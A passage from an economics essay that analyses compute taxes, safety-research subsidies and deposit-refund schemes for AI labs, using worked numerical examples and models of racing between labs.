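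Under the first-best policy for AI development, a lab would pay $r+e_x$ for capability compute, $r-e_s$ for safety compute and $r$ for compute that serves customers. If the government cannot charge $e_x$, the other two prices may no longer be the best ones. A safety subsidy of exactly $e_s$ may be too large or too small, and a tax on compute that serves customers may be worthwhile even though that compute does no harm. The right adjustments depend on how much the price of compute for one use affects the amount used for the others. If there is no such effect among the three uses, the first-best subsidy is still correct.

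### Taxing and subsidising related goods

A government that can tax a harmful good directly does not need to adjust taxes or subsidies on related goods to correct for the harm. In 1975, the economist Agnar Sandmo studied a government that must also raise revenue by taxing many harmless goods. He found that the harm from a good changes only the formula for the tax on that good. Economists call this the additivity property.

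In *A note on optimal taxation in the presence of externalities*, Kopczuk (2003) showed that the property holds whatever other taxes the government uses. The government can first add a Pigouvian tax to the price of the harmful good, then design the rest of the tax system as if the harm did not exist, using the corrected price and counting the revenue from the Pigouvian tax. The two steps depend on each other, because the government may not know the right Pigouvian rate until it has solved the whole problem. The proof requires that the government can tax the harmful good, and Kopczuk warns that the conclusion may fail once tax avoidance, evasion and administrative costs are taken into account.

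A government that could tax capability compute at $e_x$ would therefore have no safety reason to make serving customers more expensive.

In *Direct Versus Indirect Remedies for Externalities*, Green and Sheshinski (1976) showed that if a government cannot tax a harmful good, it can partly remedy the harm by taxing or subsidising the good's substitutes and complements. When people's consumption affects others to different degrees, the full optimum generally requires a different tax rate for each person, which is rarely practical. Green and Sheshinski also found cases in which the best policy uses only related goods even though a direct tax is available.

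Suppose, for example, that music players disturb the neighbours only when people play them outdoors, where they need batteries. A tax on players has to be the same for everyone, so it would also fall on people who listen indoors and bother nobody. A tax on batteries falls only on the outdoor listeners, so the best policy may be to tax batteries and leave players untaxed.

*Correcting externalities through taxes on/subsidies to related goods* (Wijkander, 1985) addresses the same problem. If there is only one related good, the rule is to tax it when people use it together with the harmful good and subsidise it when people use it instead. Either policy could apply to customer compute. If revenue from customers pays for capability research, a tax on customer compute reduces both customer compute and capability research. If customers and researchers compete for the same scarce chips, a subsidy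 for customer compute would draw chips away from capability research. The rule is less reliable with several related goods, since that subsidy could also draw chips away from safety research.

### When a tax on the wrong base backfires

A government should tax a factory's smoke or, under certain conditions, the input that produces it. Economists in the early literature often assumed that the government should tax the factory's product, but Plott (1966), in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, called this procedure "fundamentally incorrect" except under restrictive conditions.

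A tax on the product can even increase the smoke. A small bakery might burn wood until it sells enough bread to pay for a large electric oven. If a tax on bread then shrinks the bakery, it goes back to burning wood. Economists call wood an inferior input here, meaning one that a firm uses less of as its output grows. Blair (1968), in *Inferior Inputs and External Effects*, counts Plott's article among the first treatments of such inputs, though not a very explicit one. Blair analysed an inferior input that harms another firm and found that the standard remedies still work. For instance, a tax on the wood itself gives a bakery of any size a reason to burn less.

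A tax on the wrong base usually does some good, but it misses part of what a direct tax would achieve. Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf (2001), in *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, separate two effects of a tax on emissions. Firms pollute less for each unit they make (the substitution effect), and their products become more expensive, so customers buy fewer of them (the output effect). A tax on output has only the output effect. A petrol tax, for example, gives people a reason to drive less but no reason to fit pollution-control equipment.

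Using plausible numbers in their model, Fullerton and colleagues find that introducing a small emissions tax brings more than twice the gain of introducing a small output tax. The gap widens when firms can more easily replace emissions with other inputs. It may be narrower in other cases. Fullerton and West (2000), in *Tax and Subsidy Combinations for the Control of Car Pollution*, estimate that a petrol tax alone would achieve 62 percent of the gain from an ideal tax.

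A compute tax resembles an output tax. It shrinks a lab's whole operation but gives the lab no reason to do more safety research per unit of capability research. It can increase risk if the harm from less safety research outweighs the benefit from less capability research.

### The best subsidy on its own

One equation covers both the subsidy and the compute tax. Let $V(x,s,i)$ be what compute is worth to labs and their customers, after subtracting the share of expected harm that the labs bear themselves. The government charges a tax $t$ on every unit of compute and pays a subsidy $\sigma$ on every unit of safety compute. Labs and customers keep buying until the last unit is worth exactly what it costs them. With a subscript for the value of the last unit in each use, this means

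$$V_x=r+t,\qquad V_s=r+t-\sigma,\qquad V_i=r+t.$$

Each unit of compute costs society $r$. Taxes and subsidies only move money between labs and the public, so they drop out of the total as long as raising public money has no extra cost. Now let a small change in policy alter the three uses by $dx$, $ds$ and $di$. The net benefit to society changes by

$$dW=(t-e_x)\,dx+(t-\sigma+e_s)\,ds+t\,di.$$

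Each term takes the value of one more unit to its buyer, subtracts the cost $r$, and then counts the harm or benefit to everyone else. (The equation leaves out racing between labs.)

If the government uses only a subsidy, $t$ is zero and the last term disappears. The subsidy is at its best level when a small change no longer helps. Setting $dW$ to zero gives

$$\sigma^{*}=e_s-e_x\,\frac{dx}{ds}.$$

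Here $dx/ds$ is the extra capability compute that comes with each unit of safety compute the subsidy adds. If safety research has no effect on capability research, the best subsidy is the first-best rate, $e_s$. The subsidy should be smaller than $e_s$ if safety work encourages capability work and larger if safety work displaces it.

Suppose one more unit of safety compute creates a benefit of 0.8 for people outside the lab, and one more unit of capability compute creates a harm of 0.4. If each unit of safety compute adds half a unit of capability compute, the best subsidy is 0.6 per unit. If it displaces half a unit, the best subsidy is 1.0. If it adds two units, the best subsidy is zero, and if it adds more than two, the government should tax safety compute.

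Safety work can encourage capability work in more than one way. Some methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, serve both purposes. A lab that feels safer may also choose to go faster. In the earlier example, each additional unit of safety compute at the lab's original allocation leads it to add 0.94 units of capability compute, because safety research has lowered the danger to the lab itself. The effect fades as that danger shrinks. Once the lab has 4 units of safety compute, one more leads it to add only about 0.06 units of capability compute.

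Displacement is likely when a lab has a fixed stock of chips. Suppose the lab uses 50 units for capability research and 45 for customers, and takes chips for safety from both in proportion to their size. Each unit of safety compute then displaces 0.53 units of capability compute. With the same values for $e_x$ and $e_s$, the best subsidy rises to 1.01, slightly more than the full price if a unit costs 1.

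### The best compute tax on its own

If the government uses only a compute tax, $\sigma$ is zero. Setting $dW$ to zero now gives

$$t^{*}=w_x e_x-w_s e_s,\qquad w_x=\frac{dx}{dx+ds+di},\quad w_s=\frac{ds}{dx+ds+di}.$$

The weights $w_x$ and $w_s$ are the shares of the fall in compute that come from capability research and safety research. The best tax therefore equals the average external harm of the compute it removes, counting safety compute as negative harm.

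Customer compute does no external harm in this model, so the larger the share of the fall in compute use that comes from customers, the lower the average harm and therefore the tax $t^{*}$. This effect depends on how strongly customers respond to the price, not on how much compute they use. If they kept buying the same amount at any price, they would pay a great deal of tax but would not lower $t^{*}$.

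This averaging makes the best rate lower than $e_x$, but the tax's imprecision is not a reason to lower it further. Fullerton and colleagues make the same point about output taxes. If the unavailable emissions tax would have raised a product's price by 12 percent, the best output tax is 12 percent.

The second part of the formula can exceed the first, which makes $t^{*}$ negative. Any compute tax would then do more harm by reducing safety research than it would prevent by reducing capability research, so a government with no other instrument should subsidise compute.

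### A worked example

The following example applies both formulas to illustrative numbers, none of which estimates the real danger. Compute costs 1 per unit. Labs use 50 units for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 to serve customers, the split Gan assumes. Demand for each use is linear, doesn't depend on the other prices and has an initial elasticity of 1, so a tax that raises the price by 10 percent cuts each use by 10 percent. The external harm $e_x$ is 0.4 and the external benefit $e_s$ is 0.8, regardless of how much research the labs do.

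Half of any fall in compute comes from capability research and a twentieth from safety research. The best compute tax is therefore

$$t^{*}=0.5\times0.4-0.05\times0.8=0.16.$$

This tax removes 8 units of capability compute, which reduces harm to other people by 3.2. It also removes 0.8 units of safety compute, which reduces the benefit to them by 0.64. Labs and customers lose too, because they give up compute that was worth more to them than it cost to supply. With linear demand, their loss for each use is half the tax times the fall in compute, and the total across all three uses is 1.28. Subtracting both losses from 3.2 leaves a net gain of 1.28. Of the loss to labs and customers, 0.58 comes from cutting customer compute, which does nothing for safety.

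When a subsidy is the only policy used, the best rate is 0.8, because safety compute has no effect on capability compute when the demands are independent. The subsidy raises safety compute from 5 units to 9. The extra 4 units are worth 3.2 to other people but cost 1.6 more than they are worth to the labs, so the net gain is 1.6.

| Policy | Capability compute | Safety compute | Customer compute | Gain to society |
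|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Tax of 0.16 on all compute | 42 | 4.2 | 37.8 | 1.28 |
| Safety subsidy of 0.8 | 50 | 9 | 45 | 1.60 |
| Tax of 0.21, safety compute exempt | 39.5 | 5 | 35.5 | 2.11 |
| Tax of 0.21, safety compute exempt and subsidised at 0.8 | 39.5 | 9 | 35.5 | 3.71 |
| Tax of 0.4, safety and customer compute exempt, safety subsidised at 0.8 (first best) | 30 | 9 | 45 | 5.60 |

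The subsidy produces a larger gain than the tax here, but either one alone achieves less than a third of the first-best gain. Using both, with safety compute exempt from the tax, produces a gain of 3.71, more than the 2.88 total of their separate gains. The exemption stops the tax from reducing the research that the subsidy is meant to encourage.

A government that ignored dilution and taxed all compute at 0.4, the harm from a unit of capability research, would leave society 1.6 worse off than if it had done nothing. In this example, any flat tax above 0.32 is worse than no tax.

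### How far the ranking depends on the numbers

Small changes in the inputs change whether the tax or the subsidy gains more. If $e_x$ is 0.5 instead of 0.4, the best compute tax rises to 0.21 and gains 2.21, while the subsidy still gains 1.60. The tax overtakes the subsidy when $e_x$ is about 0.44. The best tax turns negative when $e_s$ exceeds ten times $e_x$, because labs do ten times as much capability research as safety research and the tax cuts both by the same percentage.

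The results also depend on responsiveness. If customers respond half as strongly to price, the tax produces a gain of 1.65 and narrowly beats the subsidy. If safety research responds half as strongly to the subsidy, the subsidy produces a gain of only 0.80, compared with 1.66 for the tax.

The split of compute makes an even larger difference. If all of Anthropic's non-safety research and internal use counts as capability, its accounts and its estimate of safety research suggest a split closer to 69 units for capability, 4 for safety and 27 for customers. With that split and the original values for everything else, the compute tax gains 2.98 and the subsidy 1.28. A tax on all compute is a better substitute for the missing tax when a company uses most of its compute for research.

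Treating $e_x$ and $e_s$ as constant also favours the tax. A compute tax doesn't reduce risk for the lab in the earlier example, because that lab's risk depends only on the ratio of capability compute to safety compute. The tax reduces both by the same percentage, so the chance of disaster stays at 5 percent and the best compute tax is zero. A safety subsidy of about 0.95 raises safety compute from 1 unit to about 4.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to just over 1 percent. The subsidy alone achieves 95 percent of the first-best gain, although the lab does slightly more capability research than before.

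Safety research is far more valuable to that lab's neighbours at the start, where one more unit gives them an expected benefit of 19 instead of 0.8. It also makes every later unit of capability research less dangerous, whereas $e_x$ in the worked example stays at 0.4 however much safety research the labs do. The choice between the two instruments therefore depends largely on how much safety work reduces the danger of further capability work. If the reduction is large, a subsidy can come close to the first best without any tax, but if safety work only removes a limited set of dangers and leaves the rest of the harm from capability research untouched, the government has to restrain capability research as well.

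### Combining a tax with refunds

Bottle deposits are a familiar example of the gain from combining the two instruments. A shop charges ten cents extra for every bottle and pays ten cents for every bottle returned. Someone who returns the bottle pays nothing overall, while someone who litters has paid a ten-cent tax on litter without anyone having to catch them.

Fullerton and Wolverton (2000), in *Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System*, extend the idea to pollution of every kind. They call the combination a two-part instrument, which pairs a tax on something that the government can observe with a subsidy for its clean uses. Consider a factory that produces $q$ from a clean input $c$ and emissions $d$, each of which costs it 1 per unit. Write $q_c$ and $q_d$ for the extra output from one more unit of each, $P$ for the price of the product and $\delta$ for the harm from one more unit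 of emissions. Under a direct tax of $\delta$ on emissions, the factory chooses its inputs so that

$$P q_d=1+\delta,\qquad P q_c=1.$$

Now suppose that the government cannot measure emissions. It taxes each unit of output at $\delta/q_d$ and subsidises each unit of the clean input at $\delta q_c/q_d$. The factory's conditions become

$$\left(P-\frac{\delta}{q_d}\right)q_d=1,\qquad \left(P-\frac{\delta}{q_d}\right)q_c=1-\frac{\delta q_c}{q_d}.$$

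Multiplying out the brackets gives the same two conditions as the tax on emissions, so the factory makes the same choices. The subsidy alone would produce the substitution effect, but it would also make the product cheaper and raise demand. The tax on output cancels that increase and reduces demand to the right level.

The same arithmetic works for compute. In the worked example, the government could tax every unit of compute at 0.4. It would refund 0.4 for each unit that a lab shows it used for customers and pay 1.2 for each unit of safety research, made up of the 0.4 refund and the 0.8 subsidy. A unit of compute would then cost 1.4 for capability research, 1 for customers and 0.2 for safety, which are the first-best prices. Labs would pay 33.6 in tax on 84 units and get back 28.8. The government would keep the remaining 4.8, the same amount it would have kept from a direct tax on capability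 research after paying the safety subsidy.

This arrangement taxes capability research without anyone having to define it. Capability research is whatever compute remains after the lab has claimed its refunds.

*The Case for a Two-Part Instrument* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 1997) describes the charge as a presumptive tax. The government taxes all production on the presumption that it is dirty, and pays the subsidy only to the extent that a firm uses a cleaner method. The tax and the subsidy can have different rates, apply to different goods, or involve different people. For example, the government could collect the tax from a chip seller or a cloud company and pay the subsidy to the lab.

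A presumption also gives firms a reason to produce evidence. Fullerton and colleagues describe a Swedish charge on nitrogen oxides from large heat and power plants. Plants without measuring equipment paid according to an assumed emission rate that was higher than the typical real rate, so they had a reason to install the equipment. If a government presumed that all compute was for capability research, labs would have a similar reason to keep records of their other uses.

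The tax and the subsidy in a two-part instrument need not look like one policy. Fullerton and Wolverton point out that a subsidy for pollution control financed by a slightly higher income tax is in effect a deposit-refund system. But if only one industry causes the pollution, the tax should be on that industry's output. A safety subsidy paid out of general taxation would therefore be a poor version of this instrument, because almost none of the tax would fall on AI labs.

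### What the government has to verify

Under a two-part instrument, the government checks claims about harmless activity instead of having to detect harmful activity. In the worked example, the policy that gains 3.71 requires the government to verify total compute and the amount used for safety research. To gain 5.60, it must also verify how much compute serves customers. That third measurement adds 1.89, more than the subsidy gains on its own, and audited accounts could supply much of the information needed.

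Labs do far more damage by mislabelling capability compute as safety research than as customer service. Suppose the first-best rates are in force and labs mislabel a tenth of their original capability compute, 5 units, as customer service. That compute escapes the tax, and the gain to society falls from 5.60 to 5.20. If labs mislabel the same 5 units as safety research, they escape the tax and collect the subsidy too. The mislabelled compute then costs them only 0.2 a unit, so they expand it to 9 units, and the gain falls to 2.00. Under the simpler policy that also taxes customers, the same mislabelling as safety research reduces the gain from 3.71 to about 0.2.

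Fullerton and Wolverton raise a similar problem with waste, where a generous payment for recycling might lead people to steal rubbish and hand it in. They suggest that the instrument may work only in favourable circumstances, and perhaps best when the subsidy is a free service, such as rubbish collection. The nearest equivalent for AI might be free compute on machines where the government or an independent body can see what researchers run.

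A government that expects some mislabelling should lower the subsidy. If half of the extra compute it induces is really used for capability research, the best rate is the average external benefit of that extra compute, $0.5\times0.8-0.5\times0.4=0.2$. With this lower subsidy and the tax of 0.4 on the rest of capability compute, the gain recovers from 2.00 to 3.80. However, genuine safety research loses most of its subsidy along with the mislabelled capability research.

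Capability research also varies in how dangerous it is. Fullerton and Wolverton consider an industry that emits several pollutants and conclude that the tax has to be set at the rate for the most harmful one, with full refunds for clean inputs and partial refunds for the milder pollutants. For AI, this would mean taxing all compute at the rate for the most dangerous research and refunding part of the tax on the rest. The government would then have to rank research projects by danger, which the two-part instrument was supposed to avoid. A single rate for all capability research would avoid this ranking, but would tax the milder projects too much and the most dangerous ones too little.

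## Does making compute more expensive make AI safer?

A tax on all compute does not change the risk if danger depends only on the ratio of capability compute to safety compute. But danger may also depend on other things, and real labs have rivals. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager account for both and work out how the price of compute affects safety.

### A race for a single prize

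Each of $n$ labs buys compute at a price $r$ and splits it between capability research, $X_p$, and safety research, $X_s$. The model has no customers, so a higher price falls entirely on research. The two kinds of compute produce performance, $p$, and safety, $s$:

$$p=BX_p^{\beta},\qquad s=AX_s^{\alpha}p^{-\theta}.$$

$A$ and $B$ measure how productive the lab is. The exponent $\beta$ describes how performance scales with compute. If it is 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its capability compute to double its performance. The exponent $\alpha$ does the same for safety. The exponent $\theta$ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If $\theta$ is 1, doubling performance halves $s$ unless the lab does more safety research. A negative $\theta$ would mean that safety becomes easier as performance rises, as it might for self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they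 both performed well and were safe.

Safety, $s$, is the odds that the lab does not cause a disaster. Odds of 19 to 1, for example, are a 95 percent chance. In the main version of the model any lab can cause a disaster, so the chance that nobody does is

$$\sigma=\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{s_j}{1+s_j}.$$

The labs compete for a prize worth 1. Each lab's chance of winning, $q_i$, is its share of total performance, so a lab with twice the performance of its only rival wins two times out of three. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every lab loses $d$. A lab therefore maximises

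$$\sigma q_i-(1-\sigma)d-r(X_s+X_p).$$

In this model, performance decides which lab gets the prize but does not make the prize larger, so the labs as a group gain nothing from spending on capability research. The fixed prize is a harsh assumption, and it affects some of the results below.

### When a higher price helps

Jensen and colleagues find that when labs are identical, a higher price of compute raises $\sigma$ if and only if

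$$\theta>\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The reason is easiest to see by combining the two production functions:

$$s=\frac{A}{B^{\theta}}\,X_s^{\alpha}X_p^{-\theta\beta}.$$

If a lab doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of safety change by a factor of $2^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$. The odds stay the same when $\alpha=\theta\beta$, as they did for the lab whose danger depended only on the ratio. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both 0.5, this happens at $\theta=1$. Doubling both inputs then multiplies the odds by 0.84 if $\theta$ is 1.5 and by 1.19 if $\theta$ is 0.5. Cheaper compute leads labs to use more of both kinds, which makes them more dangerous when $\theta$ is high and safer when it is low.

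The condition can also be stated in terms of how much safety compute a lab needs as its capabilities grow. A lab that doubles its capability compute needs $2^{\theta\beta/\alpha}$ times as much safety compute to keep the odds the same, which is 2.8 times if $\theta$ is 1.5 and 1.4 times if $\theta$ is 0.5. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, his summary of the paper, Jensen writes that more expensive compute is likely to improve safety if safety research will need a growing share of compute as capabilities increase.

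Labs would not normally cut both kinds of research by the same percentage. For identical labs, the first-order conditions are

$$rX_s=\frac{\alpha\sigma\left(\frac1n+d\right)}{1+s},\qquad rX_p=\beta\sigma\left[\frac{n-1}{n^2}-\frac{\theta\left(\frac1n+d\right)}{1+s}\right].$$

If the price of compute doubled and the odds of safety stayed the same, labs would halve the compute they use for both safety research and capability. But these cuts change the odds, and labs respond. If safety has become more likely, each lab has less to gain from safety research and shifts some compute back to capability. This offsets only part of the improvement.

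A numerical case shows how large the effects might be. Two identical labs compete for a prize of 1, and a disaster costs each of them 1. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are 0.5, and $A$ is such that each lab starts with a 95 percent chance of not causing a disaster. (These numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Chance of disaster if $\theta=1.5$ | Chance of disaster if $\theta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.8% | 9.8% |
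| Price of all compute doubles | 9.0% | 10.9% |
| Price of safety compute halves | 8.3% | 7.9% |

A 100 percent tax on compute, far higher than any rate in the earlier examples, changes the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. A government that doesn't know $\theta$ can't tell whether the tax will raise or lower that chance. Halving the price of safety compute alone reduces the risk at both values of $\theta$, and by more than the tax does at its best.

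### Cheaper compute for one lab

A government, or a company that rents out computing power, could charge labs different prices by setting a list price and offering discounts to chosen customers, as cloud companies already do for their partners. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for a single lab can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes. The other labs can no longer compete, so the favoured lab stops worrying about them and spends its cheap compute on safety.

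A smaller discount can make disaster more likely. In the two-lab case with $\theta$ at 1.5, halving the price of compute for one lab raises the chance of disaster from 9.8 to 10.0 percent. A 90 percent discount lowers it to 9.6 percent. Even a 99 percent discount leaves it at 7.5 percent, although the lab receiving it then has an 85 percent chance of winning. Near-perfect safety therefore requires making that lab's compute almost free.

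The result also requires the prize to have a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not strictly hold if labs valued better performance for its own sake. A lab with no serious rivals might then use its free compute to build stronger models sooner. The government would also have given one company a dominant position in a technology it considers dangerous, a drawback the model leaves out.

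If providing almost-free compute is too expensive or politically risky for the government, it has to decide who should get a modest discount. The obvious candidates are the lab that is best at the work and the lab that cares most about safety, but giving the discount to either can backfire.

Jensen and colleagues first give one lab twice the productivity of its rival in capability research, then offer half-price compute to one lab or both. When $\theta$ is low, both labs are willing to spend on safety. Helping the stronger lab widens the gap and pushes the weaker one to cut back on safety, so a discount for the weaker lab is better. When $\theta$ is high, helping the weaker lab only brings the two into closer competition. A discount for the stronger lab is then better because it relieves some of the pressure on the leader, but at the highest values of $\theta$ in their example, giving no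 discount is safest. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, a discount for the stronger lab is better than one for the weaker lab whenever $\theta$ is above −1.

A slight lead can be particularly dangerous. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* explains that a lab slightly behind may find it worth giving up some safety to catch up, while a lab far behind has less reason to try.

Helping the more cautious lab is no more reliable, partly because labs can be cautious for different reasons. One lab may be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the discount should go to that lab when its rival thinks safety is much easier. When they disagree less, it can be better to help the less cautious lab. If any lab can cause a disaster, even a very large disagreement does not determine which lab to help.

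A lab may instead be cautious because it expects to lose more in a disaster. In that case, a discount for its less cautious rival is safer under many of the assumptions Jensen and colleagues try. The less cautious lab gives up much more safety when it falls behind than the cautious lab does. Helping the cautious lab therefore leads its rival to cut safety further, while helping the rival gives it less reason to hurry. In one example, the discount for the less cautious lab is safer at every value of $\theta$. If safety research is made ten times as productive and capability research half as productive, the ranking reverses at high values of $\theta$.

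These results come from a computer search, not from proofs. The program starts with an estimate of each lab's spending, calculates each lab's best response to the others, and repeats the calculation until no lab would change its spending. Jensen and colleagues accept a claim if it holds at every combination of parameters they test. They tested widely, but there could be exceptions between the combinations they tried. The formula for identical labs is better supported because the first-order conditions lead to the same answer.

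The case for unconditional discounts is therefore weak. The government cannot stop a lab from using cheap compute for capability research. Jensen writes in the summary that changing prices alone does not look "especially promising", and that a discount for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Such a discount is closer to a safety subsidy than to a compute tax. It also brings back the problem of measuring safety, which a tax on all compute avoids.

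### The number of labs

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider how much compute labs have, but they focus on timing. In their model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Investing in safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to be a disaster when it arrives.

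The effect of compute policy also depends on the critical market size above which firms race even though they expect to lose from AGI. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It reduces the chance that AGI is a disaster when it arrives if the market is below the critical size, but increases that chance if the market is above it.

A small race of this kind, again with invented numbers, shows how the reversal can happen. Each of $n$ labs has resources $R$ and spends a fraction $\varphi$ of them on speed. A lab's chance of reaching AGI in any short period is proportional to the resources it spends on speed. If the first lab to arrive spent a fraction $\varphi$ on speed, the chance of disaster is $k\varphi$. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster costs every lab $d$, and the labs discount the future at a rate $\rho$. The expected payoff of lab $i$ is then

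$$U_i=\frac{\varphi_i(1-k\varphi_i)-d\sum_j k\varphi_j^2}{\rho/R+\sum_j\varphi_j}.$$

Resources appear only in $\rho/R$, so giving every lab more resources has the same effect as making them all more patient. When AGI is worth having, impatience gives labs a reason to hurry. Extra resources bring AGI soon anyway, so the labs have less reason to hurry and move some effort from speed to safety. The effect reverses when each lab expects to lose from AGI. Impatience then gives labs a reason to delay, because a later loss is less painful, and extra resources weaken that reason, so the labs move effort from safety to speed.

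The change comes where AGI is worth exactly nothing to each lab, which in this race happens when there are

$$n^{*}=2+\frac1d$$

labs. If a disaster would cost a lab half as much as a win would bring, the critical number is four. The next table uses that value, with $k$ at 0.5, and shows what happens when every lab's resources halve from an initial level of $R=\rho$.

| Number of labs | Value of AGI to each lab at the start | Chance of disaster at the start | Chance of disaster with half the resources |
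|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.20 | 29.7% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 8 | −0.10 | 36.2% | 35.8% |

Eight labs would all work towards something that makes each of them worse off because a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well stay in the race and hope to win. Dziuda, one of the three economists, gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which firms invest as fast as they can despite expecting a loss. In that model, a higher risk of catastrophe makes the region larger, so fear of disaster alone may not be enough to end a race.

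### A compute tax with few labs and with many

A compute tax reduces the amount of compute that a lab with a fixed budget can buy, and a 100 percent tax halves it. If there are only a few labs, the tax would make each of them spend a larger share of its resources on speed, and AGI would be more dangerous when it came. If there are many labs, the tax would make AGI somewhat less dangerous. In both cases the tax would delay AGI, which has some value if the world becomes better prepared in the meantime.

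The number of labs and $\theta$ affect the result through separate mechanisms. In the race with two, four or eight labs, the chance of disaster depends only on how a lab splits its resources, which removes the effect that Jensen and his co-authors study. In their model, labs do not care when the prize arrives, which removes the effect of impatience. A real industry could have both effects. A tax looks best when there are many labs and $\theta$ is above $\alpha/\beta$, and worst when there are few labs and $\theta$ is below it. In the other cases, the two effects work in opposite directions, and the result depends on which is larger.

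In the table, the number of labs matters more than their resources. Halving every lab's resources changes the chance of disaster by at most 1.2 percentage points, while going from eight labs to four reduces it by almost three. A tax could therefore do more good by driving some labs out of the market than by restraining those that stayed. The weaker labs would leave only if the fixed costs of staying in the race were high enough. Exempting small developers from the tax would make such exits less likely.

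Dziuda told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". She suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities. The article also argues for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private competitors would respond by being more careful. Both proposals would give some developers more compute, which is the opposite of what a compute tax does.

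Price may matter less than what labs know about each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. Once the danger is high relative to the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The race always ends within a known limit if each firm can see immediately when the other has stopped, but if they find out slowly enough, both may race until there is a disaster. A compute tax would make further progress less profitable, so firms might stop sooner, but it would not help a firm find out whether its rival had stopped.

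### Do more rivals always make the race worse?

The advice to tax a crowded industry and support a concentrated one depends on how rivals affect risk, and economists have found different answers. Polborn, one of the three economists behind the critical market size, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player loosens them beyond an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. A single developer would be the safest. Two competitors are the most dangerous number, and each additional one makes the players less reckless, provided the prize is small relative to the loss.

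The difference comes from who causes the danger. In Polborn's model, only the most reckless player determines the danger. A player that is more reckless than its rivals adds the same risk for itself however many rivals it has. With $n$ players, the gain in its chance of winning is proportional to $(n-1)/n^2$, which falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.19 with four and 0.11 with eight. In the race with a critical number of labs, a lab's haste does harm only if that lab finishes first. With eight labs, most of the danger to each one comes from the other seven, so its own caution does little to protect it.

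Gan finds that adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs share the work. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may do less capability research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that rivals can also move too slowly. Firms release too early when being first is a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But they may also hold back and let a rival do the risky experimenting, so too few enter the market. More expensive compute would probably make that delay worse.

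These models differ on whether each additional competitor makes things worse, so the number of labs is a weak basis for setting a tax rate, at least until someone shows whether the danger comes mainly from the leading lab or the least careful one.

### What are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\theta$?

To know whether more expensive compute would make identical labs safer, the government needs only $\alpha$ and the product $\theta\beta$. The condition $\theta>\alpha/\beta$ is the same as $\theta\beta>\alpha$, and $\theta\beta$ is the percentage by which the odds of safety fall when capability compute rises by 1 percent. This helps because researchers measure performance in many ways, and $\theta$ and $\beta$ both change with the measure while their product does not.

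A good deal of evidence supports the assumption by Jensen and colleagues that performance follows a power law in compute. They note that far less research has examined how safety scales, but they cite two papers, from 2021 and 2022, in which measures of safety also followed a power law on some tests. In the later paper, harmless language models improved with size in much the same way as helpful ones. They take this as a possible sign that cheaper compute could improve safety. The evidence is weak here because the finding concerns the number of parameters in a model rather than the amount of compute used for safety research, and polite refusals in a test don't measure the odds of avoiding a catastrophe.

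Gan assumes square-root returns to capability research, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.5. For safety, he assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has square-root returns. Quadrupling the share of compute for safety then makes learning only 1.5 times as fast, and a 1 percent increase in that share speeds up learning by about 0.25 percent. If $\alpha$ were 0.25 and $\beta$ 0.5, a compute tax would improve safety whenever $\theta$ was above 0.5. But Gan chose these assumptions for an illustrative scenario, and his figures do not translate directly into $\alpha$ because safety knowledge reduces danger exponentially in his model.

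A more capable system may be harder to test and better able to escape control, which would make $\theta$ high. Jensen and colleagues think a significant conflict between safety and performance is probably the more likely case. But more capable models can also help with safety research, which would make $\theta$ lower. Gan's equations allow the productivity of safety research to change with capability, but he holds it constant in his calculations.

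Nobody can measure $\theta$ for catastrophic risk directly, because that would require knowing how the odds of a catastrophe change from one model to the next. As a proxy, labs could record how much safety compute each new model needed to reach the same standard on a fixed set of safety tests. If that amount grew faster than capability compute, the case for a compute tax would be stronger, at least for the dangers that the tests cover. The share of compute that labs currently devote to safety can't replace this measurement, because a lab may choose to use more or less safety compute than a model needs.

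## Should a compute tax be phased in, and on what schedule?

A phased compute tax starts low and rises on a schedule the government announces in advance. The case for starting low is that the danger grows as models become more capable, and society learns more about it each year. Firms also need time to adjust, and a country that acts alone needs time to persuade others to join. But the dangerous period may be short, and a tax that is still low when that period begins will do little.

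### Time for firms and other countries

Firms' need for time to adjust justifies a lower starting rate only if harmless uses of compute can adjust sooner than research can. Labs sign contracts for chips, buildings and electricity well ahead, so they can't cut much in the first year of a tax. But if every use of compute responds half as strongly, the formula for the best compute tax still gives the same rate, though the tax does less good. In the worked example, the best tax on all compute was 0.16 per unit. If research responds half as strongly as customers do in the first year, the best tax for that year is 0.11, because a larger share of the compute it removes was serving customers.

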